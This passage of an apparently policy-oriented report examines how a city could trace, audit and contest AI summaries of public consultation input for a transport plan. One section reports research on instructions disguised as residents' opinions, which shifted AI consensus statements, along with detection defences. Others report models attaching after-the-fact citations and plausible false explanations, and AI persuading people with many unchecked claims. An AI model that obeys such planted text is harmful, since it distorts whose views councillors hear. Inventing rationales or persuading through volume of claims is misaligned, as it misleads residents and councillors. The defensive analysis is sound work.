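| Time for similarity links | 10 minutes | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Time for removal tests | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Model charges for the whole system | $8 | $80 | $800 |

Removal tests add 50 to 60 per cent to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. Zaghouani has not implemented the pipeline, so these figures are estimates based on the cost of its components. By these estimates, the transport city could probably afford the tests, but time might be an obstacle because the specification doesn't set how many times to repeat each removal. If 15 minutes covers one regeneration per removal, 20 repeats would take five hours unless the city ran them in parallel.

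The pipeline also needs protection against people who want credit for the text. A parking campaign could submit paraphrases of popular contributions so that the software links clauses to its members. Zaghouani suggests planting such paraphrases as a test and requires that fewer than 10 per cent of the top three sources change. He admits that determined attackers might still succeed.

### How often the links are right

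Most measurements of citation accuracy come from fields other than public consultation. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025), 76 per cent of 1,146 citations were relevant, and the cited evidence fully supported 76 per cent of the claims tested. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations in answers to biomedical questions. Where a citation pointed to a real paper, the paper failed to support the claim in about 8 to 13 per cent of cases for one model and 57 to 65 per cent for another, depending on the AI judge. A buyer therefore can't assume that one model's error rate applies to another.

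Checking that a source supports a statement does not show that the model used that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, whose sources support the statement, from faithful ones, whose sources the model used. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a source that fits. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57 per cent of citations lacked faithfulness. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) adds a control to an existing test and reports a rate of about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models to give correct answers did not lower this rate.

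*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents, and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. The city should therefore treat the summarising model's own citations as suggestions and test them separately. The model's explanations call for the same caution. If a councillor asks why it left out ramps, it will probably give a sensible reason, such as the small number of requests, whether or not that was the cause.

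Software can help check links, but it tends to accept weak ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed 69 per cent of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. *GANDR* (2026) tests a checker for legal answers. The checker caught 87.5 per cent of the claims that law-trained annotators questioned, but often misidentified what was wrong with them. An automatic checker can therefore filter the links but cannot replace the city's two human checkers.

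### When a trace misleads

A reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct link, for example by mistaking similarity for influence. The sentence "The city should make transport inclusive" resembles a contribution about inclusive fares, but the model may have written it because such phrases are common in transport plans. A contribution can also influence a sentence it doesn't resemble. A resident's complaint about council tax might lead the model to add "where affordable" to the sentence on ramps, and a similarity score would probably miss the connection.

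Contributions can also influence a synthesis without being fairly represented in it. Suppose the clause about "inclusive design" disappears when the city removes the 12 access contributions. This shows that they influenced the text, but the text still doesn't mention ramps. In Zaghouani's worked example, the removal test gives a score of 0.72 and "confirms causal influence", but the access theme's best similarity to any clause is only 0.52. He would flag a theme as under-represented below 0.7. Every minority could likewise score well on a removal test in the kind of summary that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found to under-represent them.

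Random variation causes a less obvious error. Suppose the tool mentions ramps in 70 per cent of its summaries, with or without the woman's message. If the city runs it once with her message and once without, there is a 21 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the first summary mentions ramps. Her message would then seem to be the reason, though it had no effect.

The remedy is to repeat both versions and compare how often the sentence appears. The figures below are invented.

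| Contributions used | Runs that mention ramps, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 14 |
| All except the woman's message | 13 |
| All except the 12 on access | 2 |

Removing her message lowers the rate by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29, so the test has found no effect. Removing all 12 lowers it by 60 points, with a margin of about 24, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Twenty runs are enough to detect only large effects, and the city would need about 350 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 70 to 60 per cent. It should also shuffle the contributions each time, because models can give more weight to texts near the start or end of the input.

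### Whether the same inputs give the same text

In practice, a model's output varies even with random selection turned off. Most models allow this through a setting called temperature; at zero, the model always picks the likeliest next fragment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause of the remaining variation to the way servers handle requests. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects that order. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different texts.

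Engineers can prevent this if they control the server. The laboratory's fix slowed the system by 61.5 per cent, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent with improved software. With either fix, an auditor could reproduce a summary word for word, provided the city had kept the model and used the same equipment. A removal test would still need repeated runs, because taking out any contribution changes the input and can change a word by accident.

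A city that rents a model from a supplier usually can't control the server, but its auditor can still run the tool 20 times on the stored contributions and check whether the same points recur. If 14 of the summaries mention ramps and the councillors received one of the six that don't, they should know. But a point that recurs can still be inaccurate. CU Anschutz's *AI-Assisted Thematic Analysis in a Quality Improvement Evaluation* describes an AI analysis of interviews that consistently produced four themes grounded in the data and two that rested on subtle misrepresentations, which only people who knew the interviews well could catch.

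### What the city must log

None of these checks is possible afterwards unless the city has kept the records. The log should contain:

- **Contributions:** each one as the city received it, with the time, any transcript or translation, and the reason for any decision to skip or filter it.
- **Prompts:** the full wording of every instruction to the model, including earlier versions.
- **Model:** the supplier, the exact version, the date of each run and any identifier the supplier gives for its system. OpenAI, for example, provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes.
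- **Settings:** the temperature, the length limit, the order and grouping of the contributions, and the seed (the number that starts the random choices), where the supplier offers one.
- **Outputs:** the themes, links and drafts from every run, including those that nobody used.
- **Human edits:** who changed what, when and why.

The record of human edits matters as much as information about the model. If an official deletes the sentence on ramps to save space, a removal test on the model's draft will still show that the 12 influenced it, even though the councillors never saw that sentence. Discarded drafts show whether the city followed its rule on the number of runs.

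*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades such records from T0 (no record) to T4. Full logs with model versions, settings and drafts reach T3. To reach T4, they must also be verifiable by an outsider, for instance through signed records or a trusted third party. The transport city could reach T4 with little extra work by giving an independent auditor a signed copy of the log before the councillors meet. Without that copy, the auditor has to trust that nobody altered the log later.

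### Privacy and candour

A complete log also records what named or recognisable people think. Removing names gives the woman little protection, because her neighbours may recognise her from a quotation about wheelchair access on a particular bus route. Members of small groups face the greatest risk of being identified, and also have the greatest need for tracing. If residents expect the city to publish their words, some will leave out the detail that makes their case persuasive, such as a fall while boarding.

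Zaghouani proposes letting participants choose who can see their links, adding random noise to published statistics and keeping as little data as possible afterwards. Noise works better for large groups than small ones. An error of three hardly matters in a count of 150, but it changes a count of 12 to 9 or 15. Deleting data early protects residents but prevents a later audit.

The city can reduce the conflict by giving each inspector only what they need to answer their question. The woman uses a private code to see her own contribution and its links. Councillors see headcounts and the quotations that residents have agreed to release, while the auditor sees everything under a duty of confidentiality. The city keeps the log until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, then deletes the identifying parts. It should explain these arrangements before anyone contributes. Journalists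 and other residents would see less than under full publication, so they would depend more on the auditor's independence.

### Disclosure that people can use

Even a well-kept log may not help participants. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that disclosure is meaningful only if an organisation can produce it, it relates to people's experience of the service, and it makes it possible for them to act. They draw on earlier research that separates visibility, where information is accessible, from transparency, where people can engage with it. An authority can hide information by releasing so much data that nobody finds it.

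By this standard, a file of similarity scores would not help the woman much. A page that shows her message beside the clause about "inclusive design" relates to her experience, because she can see at once that the clause leaves out the ramps. The page becomes actionable when she can challenge the clause and the city has to respond.

A record that only experts can read, such as the auditor's log, can still meet this standard if somebody has the power and the time to use it. Murray-Rust and colleagues count damage to an organisation's reputation and pressure from regulators as routes to change, and they note that a freedom of information request may mean little to one resident but a great deal to an organised group. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to explain precisely which inputs led a language model to a particular word, and cite the view that people can contest a decision without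 fully understanding how it was made. The woman doesn't need a removal test to object that the summary leaves out ramps. If the city can afford only part of the pipeline, it should start with the page that lets her look up her message.

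## Letting participants correct the record

A resident who looks up her message may find that the draft misrepresents it, but finding the error doesn't correct it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a similar problem for a woman whose loan application an algorithm rejects. The lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debts are too high for her income. She understands the decision, but she can't challenge it because she can't check whether the lender had the right data or treated similar applicants the same way.

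Contestability is participants' power to challenge how a synthesis represents them and to get an answer or a change. It has four parts:

- Notice. Participants learn how the draft represents them, that they may object, and by when.
- A way to object that people can use without expert help.
- Someone obliged to answer, with reasons, by a deadline.
- A possible change to the text before the deciding body uses it.

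*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends much the same when AI contributes to decisions about people, and adds that the reconsideration must be impartial. In the transport case, this means the official who approved the draft shouldn't rule on objections to it.

A duty to answer takes staff time, which may tempt a city to drop it, but it leaves officials free to refuse and doesn't require individual letters. In United States federal rulemaking, agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and the courts require them to respond to the significant ones. Agencies often give one reply to everyone who made the same argument. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to match comments with agencies' responses. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent.

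An objection is different from a change of mind. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly separates people who think a decision is wrong from those who accept it as correct but want a different result. "I asked for ramps and the draft leaves them out" is a correction, while "I now think fares matter more" is a new contribution and doesn't mean the tool made a mistake. The city should ask residents on its form which they mean.

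### Four features that fall short

Suppliers may offer several features as a way for participants to correct a synthesis. None of the four below has all the parts.

| Feature | Notice | Way to object | Someone must answer | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback box | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Critique round | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Disagree with this prediction" button | Of the prediction only | Yes, but without reasons | No | To the prediction, perhaps not the text |
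| Live review of themes | For those present | Yes, aloud | Only if the organisers require it | Yes, during the meeting |

A feedback box collects objections, but nobody has to read them. The critique round in the Habermas Machine does more, because it uses participants' critiques to revise the group's statement. But participants get no reasons for the revision, so someone who objected that the first statement omitted ramps may find them omitted again and not learn why.

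A button that lets participants correct the record suits a tool that predicts how they would vote. If the tool predicts that a woman who uses a wheelchair would approve a draft about "inclusive design", her click may correct the prediction, but it won't change the draft unless someone has linked the draft to the predictions.

Live review is the most promising of the four. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that records small-group discussions on participants' phones and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge and refine them. As the post notes, better analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative. People who weren't there can't correct the themes, and a resident who is alone in wanting ramps has to object in front of everyone else. Live review also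 doesn't cover a summary that staff write from the themes a week later.

People may not use a correction channel even when it is well designed. On *Habermolt*, where AI agents submit opinions on people's behalf, users can edit or withdraw those opinions at any time. A weekly email shows each user the action that the software rates most likely to misrepresent them, with a link for correcting it. Yet only 8 of 91 users had revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may never have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they were well represented. The transport city should likewise not treat a lack of objections as approval. It could send each resident their own contribution beside the sentence that draws on it and ask whether the sentence covers their point.

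### One objection to "inclusive design"

In Zaghouani's example, one of the 12 residents objects that the clause on "inclusive design" doesn't mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software drafts three alternatives, and the objector chooses one. The software then rescores the statement and logs the change. This all happens within one round, and no facilitator has to intervene.

Suppose the woman who left the voice message is the objector, and the software offers her these alternatives:

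1. "Inclusive design should take account of wheelchair users."
2. "Every new bus should have a ramp that passengers can use unaided."
3. "Every new bus should have a ramp that passengers can use unaided, even if this delays extra services."

Zaghouani specifies that the alternatives should keep their links to the contributions and vary the "surface form". Strictly, that allows only the first alternative, because the other two add a demand that wasn't in the clause. The tool should also be allowed to draft from her message.

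She chooses the third. The original example doesn't specify who confirms that the other participants still accept the changed sentence. The new score includes predicted support, but nobody asks the residents. A commuter who was happy with "inclusive design" may object to a delay in extra services, and the statement would still be presented as representing him. Zaghouani proposes that the whole group vote on the final text, but by then the commuter may not notice that one clause has changed, and he can't reject that clause without rejecting the rest.

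The other 11 residents in her group haven't agreed either. One of them may care more about repairing the ramps on existing buses than about new vehicles.

Who needs to confirm the change depends on what the sentence claims. "Twelve residents asked for a ramp on every new bus that passengers can use unaided" reports what 12 people said, so only they need to check it. "Residents want a ramp on every new bus" is a claim about everybody, so the city has to ask everybody. It could show all 200 the old and new wording side by side for three days and let them accept either or neither, but it should not count silence as consent.

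In the invented slate figures, 139 residents supported ramps even if extra services had to wait. If the result here were similar, the city could adopt the new sentence and print the figure beside it. If most residents rejected the new sentence, the city should still print the one about what the 12 asked for, because a majority can decide what the group proposes but not what the 12 wrote.

### The rules of the procedure

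**Who may object.** *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) lists a system's operators, the people it affects and third parties among those who can challenge its decisions. In the transport case, residents should be able to object about their own contributions, staff should be able to object to any error they find, and a disability organisation should be able to object on behalf of a resident who asks for help. Zaghouani's form requires the disputed clause, the original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. If the draft had left out disability access, the woman would have had no clause to dispute, so the form also needs an option for "my point is missing". People who contributed by voice should be able to object by voice.

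**How many times.** Zaghouani suggests three challenges per participant per round, with more for members of under-represented groups. His example of a formula is

allowance = 3 + 2 × (1 − p)

where p is the group's proportion. If that means its share of participants, the 12 residents (6 per cent) would get 4.88 challenges each. Applied to everyone, the formula would give a member of a 47-person group 4.53, and both figures round to five. It helps small groups only if the city reserves it for them and leaves everyone else with three. It also depends on the software recognising the group, which fails if the sorting has put the 12 under "service quality".

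*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries tend to under-represent small groups, so these groups do need extra protection. But extra challenges only help people who already object. The woman needs somebody to take one objection seriously more than she needs the chance to make five. Staff time would be better spent asking each of the 12 whether the draft covers their point.

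The tool can correct "lamp" to "ramp" without a facilitator once the speaker confirms the error, and it can propose new wording. A person should make the decision when a change affects what other residents appear to support, when two objections conflict, or when the city wants to refuse. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports interviews with 21 community members, many of whom accepted AI for tagging, grouping and flagging material but wanted people to make the final decisions on analysis and wording. The sample is small, but it suggests that residents may not welcome a procedure that can run without a facilitator.

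A correction must also be applied to everything that depends on the error. On Habermolt, correcting an agent's profile changes its future contributions but not its earlier ones. If the transport city corrects "lamp" to "ramp" only in the transcript, the message may remain under street lighting and the count for ramps will still be one short.

Zaghouani suggests that 20 per cent of active participants should be able to trigger reconsideration of the text. If all 200 residents are active, that takes 40 people, so the 12 would need 28 allies, while a parking campaign with 48 supporters could trigger it alone. If only 60 residents are active in that round, the 12 are enough. The rules therefore have to define "active". A threshold is reasonable for reopening a whole statement that people dislike, but a single resident should be able to get a misreported contribution reviewed.

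Zaghouani's target for ruling on a challenge is four hours. With three challenges each, 200 residents could file 600. At ten minutes per challenge, that is 100 hours of work, or 25 reviewers for four hours. One reviewer could handle twenty challenges in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Four hours makes sense at a one-day assembly where the afternoon session depends on the morning's text. In a consultation that lasts weeks, a limit of five working days would leave time to read the contributions, provided the councillors don't meet before the rulings are in.

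A short deadline can also encourage empty replies. Zaghouani proposes checking the logs to confirm that every challenge received a response in time, but an automatic "thank you for your feedback" could pass that check. The city should require each response to state what changed or explain why nothing did.

The city should log the objection, the wording before and after, the alternatives the tool offered, who ruled and why, and how long it took. If the city refuses a change, the objector should be able to attach a short note to the synthesis so that councillors see the dispute even if the reviewer got it wrong.

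### Protecting the record from manipulation

Any channel that lets residents influence the text also lets campaigns influence it. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) argues that AI summaries change how people write, because a source's value now depends on how the summary represents it. The paper covers multi-source summaries in general, but consultations create the same incentive. In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people who had their agents state demands in numbers gained less influence if they also told the agents to exaggerate, so strategic input need not look extreme.

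**Flooding** means submitting so much material that it crowds out everyone else's. Zaghouani proposes flagging people who submit unusually fast, using a cut-off of three standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average. Applied to the number of messages per person, this cut-off works against a few offenders but can fail against many. If 10 of the 200 residents send 30 messages each and the rest send one, the cut-off is about 21 and the software catches all ten. If 25 residents send 30 each, they raise the average and the spread enough to push the cut-off to about 33, and the software catches none of them. A fixed limit per person avoids this problem, but the city must be able to tell which messages come from the same person, which it could do for 200 residents with invitation codes.

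Both defences can hurt honest people. If a support worker helps 12 disabled residents submit their views from one computer in an afternoon, the submissions may look like a flood. Identity checks may deter people who distrust the authorities. The city could register helpers in advance and accept contributions in person at a library.

Near-duplicate submissions are common in federal rulemaking. In data collected by Spangher and colleagues, a single campaign sent about 98,000 nearly identical comments to a 2017 review of national monuments. Across 10.8 million comments, 424 sets of at least 1,000 near-duplicates made up 20.3 per cent of the total. The researchers grouped such comments with MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two documents overlap in their short runs of text. For example, "every new bus must have a working ramp" contains six runs of three words. Replacing "working" with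 "usable" leaves four of them unchanged. The two sentences have eight different runs between them, so their similarity is 50 per cent. In a long letter, changing one word would barely lower the similarity.

Each set then counts as one text, so a campaign can't dominate the analysis by repetition. But the method fails when sentences are reworded and reordered, and Spangher and colleagues call reliable detection of deeper paraphrase an open research problem. They also didn't try to identify comments written by AI. Software that compares meanings would catch more paraphrases, but it would also group comments from honest people who have the same problem, such as the 12.

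Merging duplicate submissions creates a further problem if the city also counts the people who sent them as one person. Residents who sign a disability organisation's template letter still hold the view, even though they didn't write the words. The city should use the shared text once when it drafts the synthesis but count every verified person who submitted it.

**Text aimed at the model** is an instruction disguised as an opinion, intended to make the software favour one side or ignore the others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested this by replacing one opinion in small groups from the Habermas Machine experiments with such a text, then comparing the resulting consensus statements. Texts written to win support for the proposal moved the statement to agreement in 79 per cent of cases where the original took no clear side, and in 58 per cent where it opposed the proposal.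 Groups with finely balanced opinions were therefore the easiest to manipulate. The tests used fairly small models and three to six opinions at a time, so they don't show how much one text could change a statement based on 200 opinions.

A detector caught 99 per cent of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. But these texts were of a known kind, and the researchers warn that attackers may adapt. They therefore added a step that reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons before it reaches the drafting model. This removes much of the hostile language, but it can lose nuance or introduce errors. The woman's account of being left at the stop might become "supports accessibility". The researchers also trained the model to count stances and follow the majority. This can protect the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it would not help keep the 12 residents' demand in the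 text.

Detectors can also make mistakes in ordinary use. A resident who writes "forget the earlier plan and start again" is addressing the council, but a filter may flag this as a command to the software. Zaghouani proposes quarantining suspected texts, logging the review and allowing an appeal, which is better than deleting them. With only 200 contributions, one staff member can read every flagged text the same day.

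*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* instead scores sources by how well they agree with each other and filters out content with weak support. In a consultation, this could remove invented claims, but it could also remove true ones that few people can confirm. Most residents don't know whether the ramps on the woman's route work. When a claim lacks agreement, the city should check it rather than drop it.

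**Organised groups** can exploit the challenge procedure. A parking campaign with 48 supporters could file 144 challenges in one round, which would take a reviewer 24 hours. The city can group objections that make the same point and answer them together, as American agencies do. The shared answer may not fit someone whose point is slightly different, so each reply should let the recipient ask for a separate ruling.

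Limiting residents to objections about their own contributions also helps. The campaign's supporters can complain that the draft misreports their views on parking, but they can't use the procedure to weaken the sentence on ramps. They can still vote against that sentence when the city asks all 200 residents. But a resident who spots an error about somebody else has to report it to staff, who may be slow to act.

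These rules should not penalise people for acting together. A disability organisation that helps the 12 write their objections is also organising a campaign, and it may be the only reason some of them object. The city should act against false identities and repeated filings, which it can check for without judging anyone's motives.

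## Keeping the decision with people

Even after residents have corrected a synthesis, the councillors may give it too much weight. An output is advisory if the deciding body weighs it as one input among others and can reject it without unusual disruption. If councillors adopt a draft without reading it, they haven't weighed it, even if they could easily have rejected it. And a draft they have read closely and disagree with is still more than advice if rejecting it means missing the deadline for next year's budget.

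### Advisers and authorities

An adviser gives people one more reason to consider, while an authority's directive replaces their own weighing of the reasons. This account of authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, for Raz, a directive gives people a "preemptive" reason, which is both a reason to do what the authority says, whatever that is, and a reason not to act on certain other considerations. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light even though she knows she is late, because she doesn't weigh her hurry against the law.

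The red-light example comes from Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's account from action to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, observes that philosophers usually treat experts as authorities of this kind, and argues for treating them as advisers instead. Suppose that, according to the transport synthesis, residents most want more frequent buses. A councillor who treats the synthesis as advice considers it together with the cost, a letter she has received about broken ramps, and her own view of what the city owes disabled passengers. If she treats it as an authority, she no longer takes the letter into account.

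### Whether to defer to a better-informed tool

An obvious objection is that the councillor should defer to the tool, because it has processed all 200 contributions and she may have read ten. Raz offered an argument for deference that Lackey calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose the tool and the councillor disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions of fact, and the tool is right on 70 of them. If she always defers, she gets 70 right. If she weighs the evidence herself, giving the tool's answers some extra weight but keeping her own in half the cases, without knowing which half to choose, she can expect 35 correct answers from the tool and 15 of her own, which is 20 fewer than if she always deferred.

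The argument works only if she has no other relevant information, a condition Raz states himself. If she can recognise 20 of the tool's 30 errors because she has opened the linked contributions or travelled on the route, she can override those and get 90 right. Good links from the synthesis to its sources therefore weaken the case for deferring to it.

Lackey also objects that someone who defers completely has no rational way to reject a plainly false claim. If the tool reports that nobody mentioned disability access, a councillor with the woman's letter on her desk should not set the letter aside. Hexsel defends a narrower deference, which permits disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Something similar would suit headcounts, with councillors accepting the tool's figure unless they have specific evidence of an error. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory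 Expert* raises the danger that a habit of deferring to human experts attracts people who want to exploit it. Likewise, a supplier or official who knows that councillors always accept the tool's synthesis has more reason to slant it.

None of this justifies deferring to a tool on conflicts of value. To establish a tool's track record, people need a way to check its answers that does not depend on the dispute itself. An engineer can count the buses with working ramps, but nobody can check in this way whether a tool is right about whether boarding unaided matters more than having a bus every ten minutes. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who says that we have no such independent check for moral expertise.

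McGrath's point still allows some deference on moral matters. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and relies on a colleague who is good at it. Likewise, councillors who have never used a wheelchair should probably rely on disabled residents to tell them what makes a bus unusable. But this is a reason to trust people with the relevant experience, which the software doesn't have. Councillors, unlike a program, also answer to voters for the trade-offs they make. Enríquez and colleagues similarly want language models kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions, but would allow them a larger role in informal public discussion.

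Most real questions mix facts and values, so the city should separate them before the meeting.

| Question | Kind | Whose answer to use |
|---|---|---|
| How many residents asked for ramps? | Fact | The tool's count, after a check of the links |
| How many buses have no working ramp? | Fact | The depot's inspection records |
| How long would new ramps delay extra services? | Forecast | Transport staff, with a range |
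| Is the delay worth it? | Value | The councillors |

The second question is easy to get wrong because a tool that reads consultation responses has information only about what residents say about ramps. It has more information than the councillors about the responses, but not about the buses themselves.

### How advice gains authority

De facto authority is the power an output has when people follow it in practice, whatever its formal status. The term usually describes states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has it when its subjects generally obey because many of them believe the state has the right to rule. A synthesis can gain such power even if nobody thinks it has a right to direct the council.

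It helps if the councillors think about the subject before they read the draft. Otherwise, they may adopt its categories along with its facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted towards those the model suggested.

The draft can also set the agenda. A clerk planning a two-hour meeting will probably use the synthesis's five headings as the discussion items. A councillor who wants to talk about ramps must then ask for a sixth item, and the chair may refuse because there is no time, which would exclude the subject without a vote.

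People also scrutinize a text less when it seems neutral. A councillor who receives a leaflet from the parking campaign will ask who wrote it and why, but she may not ask this about an AI summary. Cohen and Kugelberg suspected that an impression of objectivity influenced participants in the Habermas Machine experiments in this way.

Finally, rejecting the draft may take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The city creates the same obstacle if a councillor can accept a synthesis with one click but must write a memo to refuse it.

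### Individuals follow wrong advice and ignore good advice

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that distinguishes complacency, a tendency to rely on the system, from bias in the narrower sense of adopting its advice without checking it. Excessive reliance can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A councillor who reads a summary that omits ramps risks the second error.

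In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7 per cent of all assessments) replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts' errors larger.

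*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports much higher rates among tutors and lay people judging educational material. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and lay people 76 per cent. Some of these mistakes would have happened without the AI, but a comparison group that saw no AI suggestions was wrong significantly less often. Expertise helped somewhat, but councillors are often lay people on the subjects they decide.

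*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, found that both cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants in both groups made their own identification before receiving the advice. This is a good reason not to assume that every reader will follow an AI's advice. But the experiment measured automation bias only as following wrong advice, so it can't show whether people would notice something the AI had left out.

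Showing people several AI outputs has mixed effects. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how individuals respond to advice from panels of AIs. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve it further. People relied too much on the AIs when they strongly agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. A slate of syntheses might have similar effects, although its texts represent different residents and aren't competing answers to one question. If one model wrote several texts that agree, the city should tell readers so, because people tend to treat related sources as independent and become overconfident, as Enríquez and colleagues point out.

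### Evidence from groups

A council might catch more errors than one person, because only one member has to notice a mistake. But the councillors all read the same draft, so they are likely to miss the same things, and a member who notices an omission still has to convince the others.

Groups are often bad at using information that only one member has. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three people that had to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member privately received two more, so the group had ten facts per candidate. Members could reliably identify the best candidate only by sharing their private facts. Groups without help revealed on average only 1.7 of the six private facts about that candidate.

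In two-thirds of the groups, a language model facilitated the chat without being told which candidate was best. After each chat message, it rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest rating exceeded 70, it sent the corresponding message, either to everyone or privately to one person. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 with private facilitators, and 15 of 46 with none.

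This is encouraging evidence for tools that help a group talk without recommending an answer. However, a group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from dissenters joining a majority that was already right. Participants also earned a bonus for agreeing on the best candidate, while a council has no correct answer to agree on and may need to record a lasting disagreement.

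Because the model had no answer to offer, the experiment doesn't show how groups respond to AI recommendations. But it does suggest that if groups talk mostly about what everyone knows, councillors will talk more about the synthesis, which they have all received, than about a letter that only one of them has read. The results from pathologists and tutors could therefore underestimate the influence of a synthesis on a council. They could also overestimate it, since councillors argue in public and have political opponents who look for mistakes.

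### AI that sets out to persuade

Besides summaries, many tools now include a chatbot that answers questions about the material. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such a system can be when its operator tells it to persuade. Four experiments with 6,923 people compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them about 13 points more than that unrelated chat.

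The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

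In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading is little help to a council that votes the day after the conversation and signs a bus contract the following month.

The AI also influenced how much people donated. In one experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports no change in behaviour. Some of its 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity, either alone or after discussing it with a chatbot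 or a human adviser. The results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise donations, whereas participants in the other experiment were discussing a decision with an adviser.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied private chats between strangers, so their figures don't predict how a council would vote. The figures still give the city good reasons to limit the length of a chatbot's answers and check the facts it uses. Labelling the chatbot as AI is not enough, because such labels did not make messages less persuasive in work the researchers cite.

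### Recording a view and discussing the reasons

One common safeguard is to have people record a view before they see the AI's. For the transport plan, each councillor could write down which option she favours, her main reason, and what would change her mind. The record also makes the tool's influence measurable. Researchers use a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final view − first view) / (AI's view − first view)

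Suppose a councillor first wants to spend 30 per cent of next year's bus budget on ramps, the draft proposes 10 per cent, and she settles on 15 per cent. Her weight of advice is (15 − 30) / (10 − 30), or 0.75, meaning she moved three-quarters of the way to the draft's figure. The draft may have contained good reasons, so a high weight of advice doesn't prove over-reliance.

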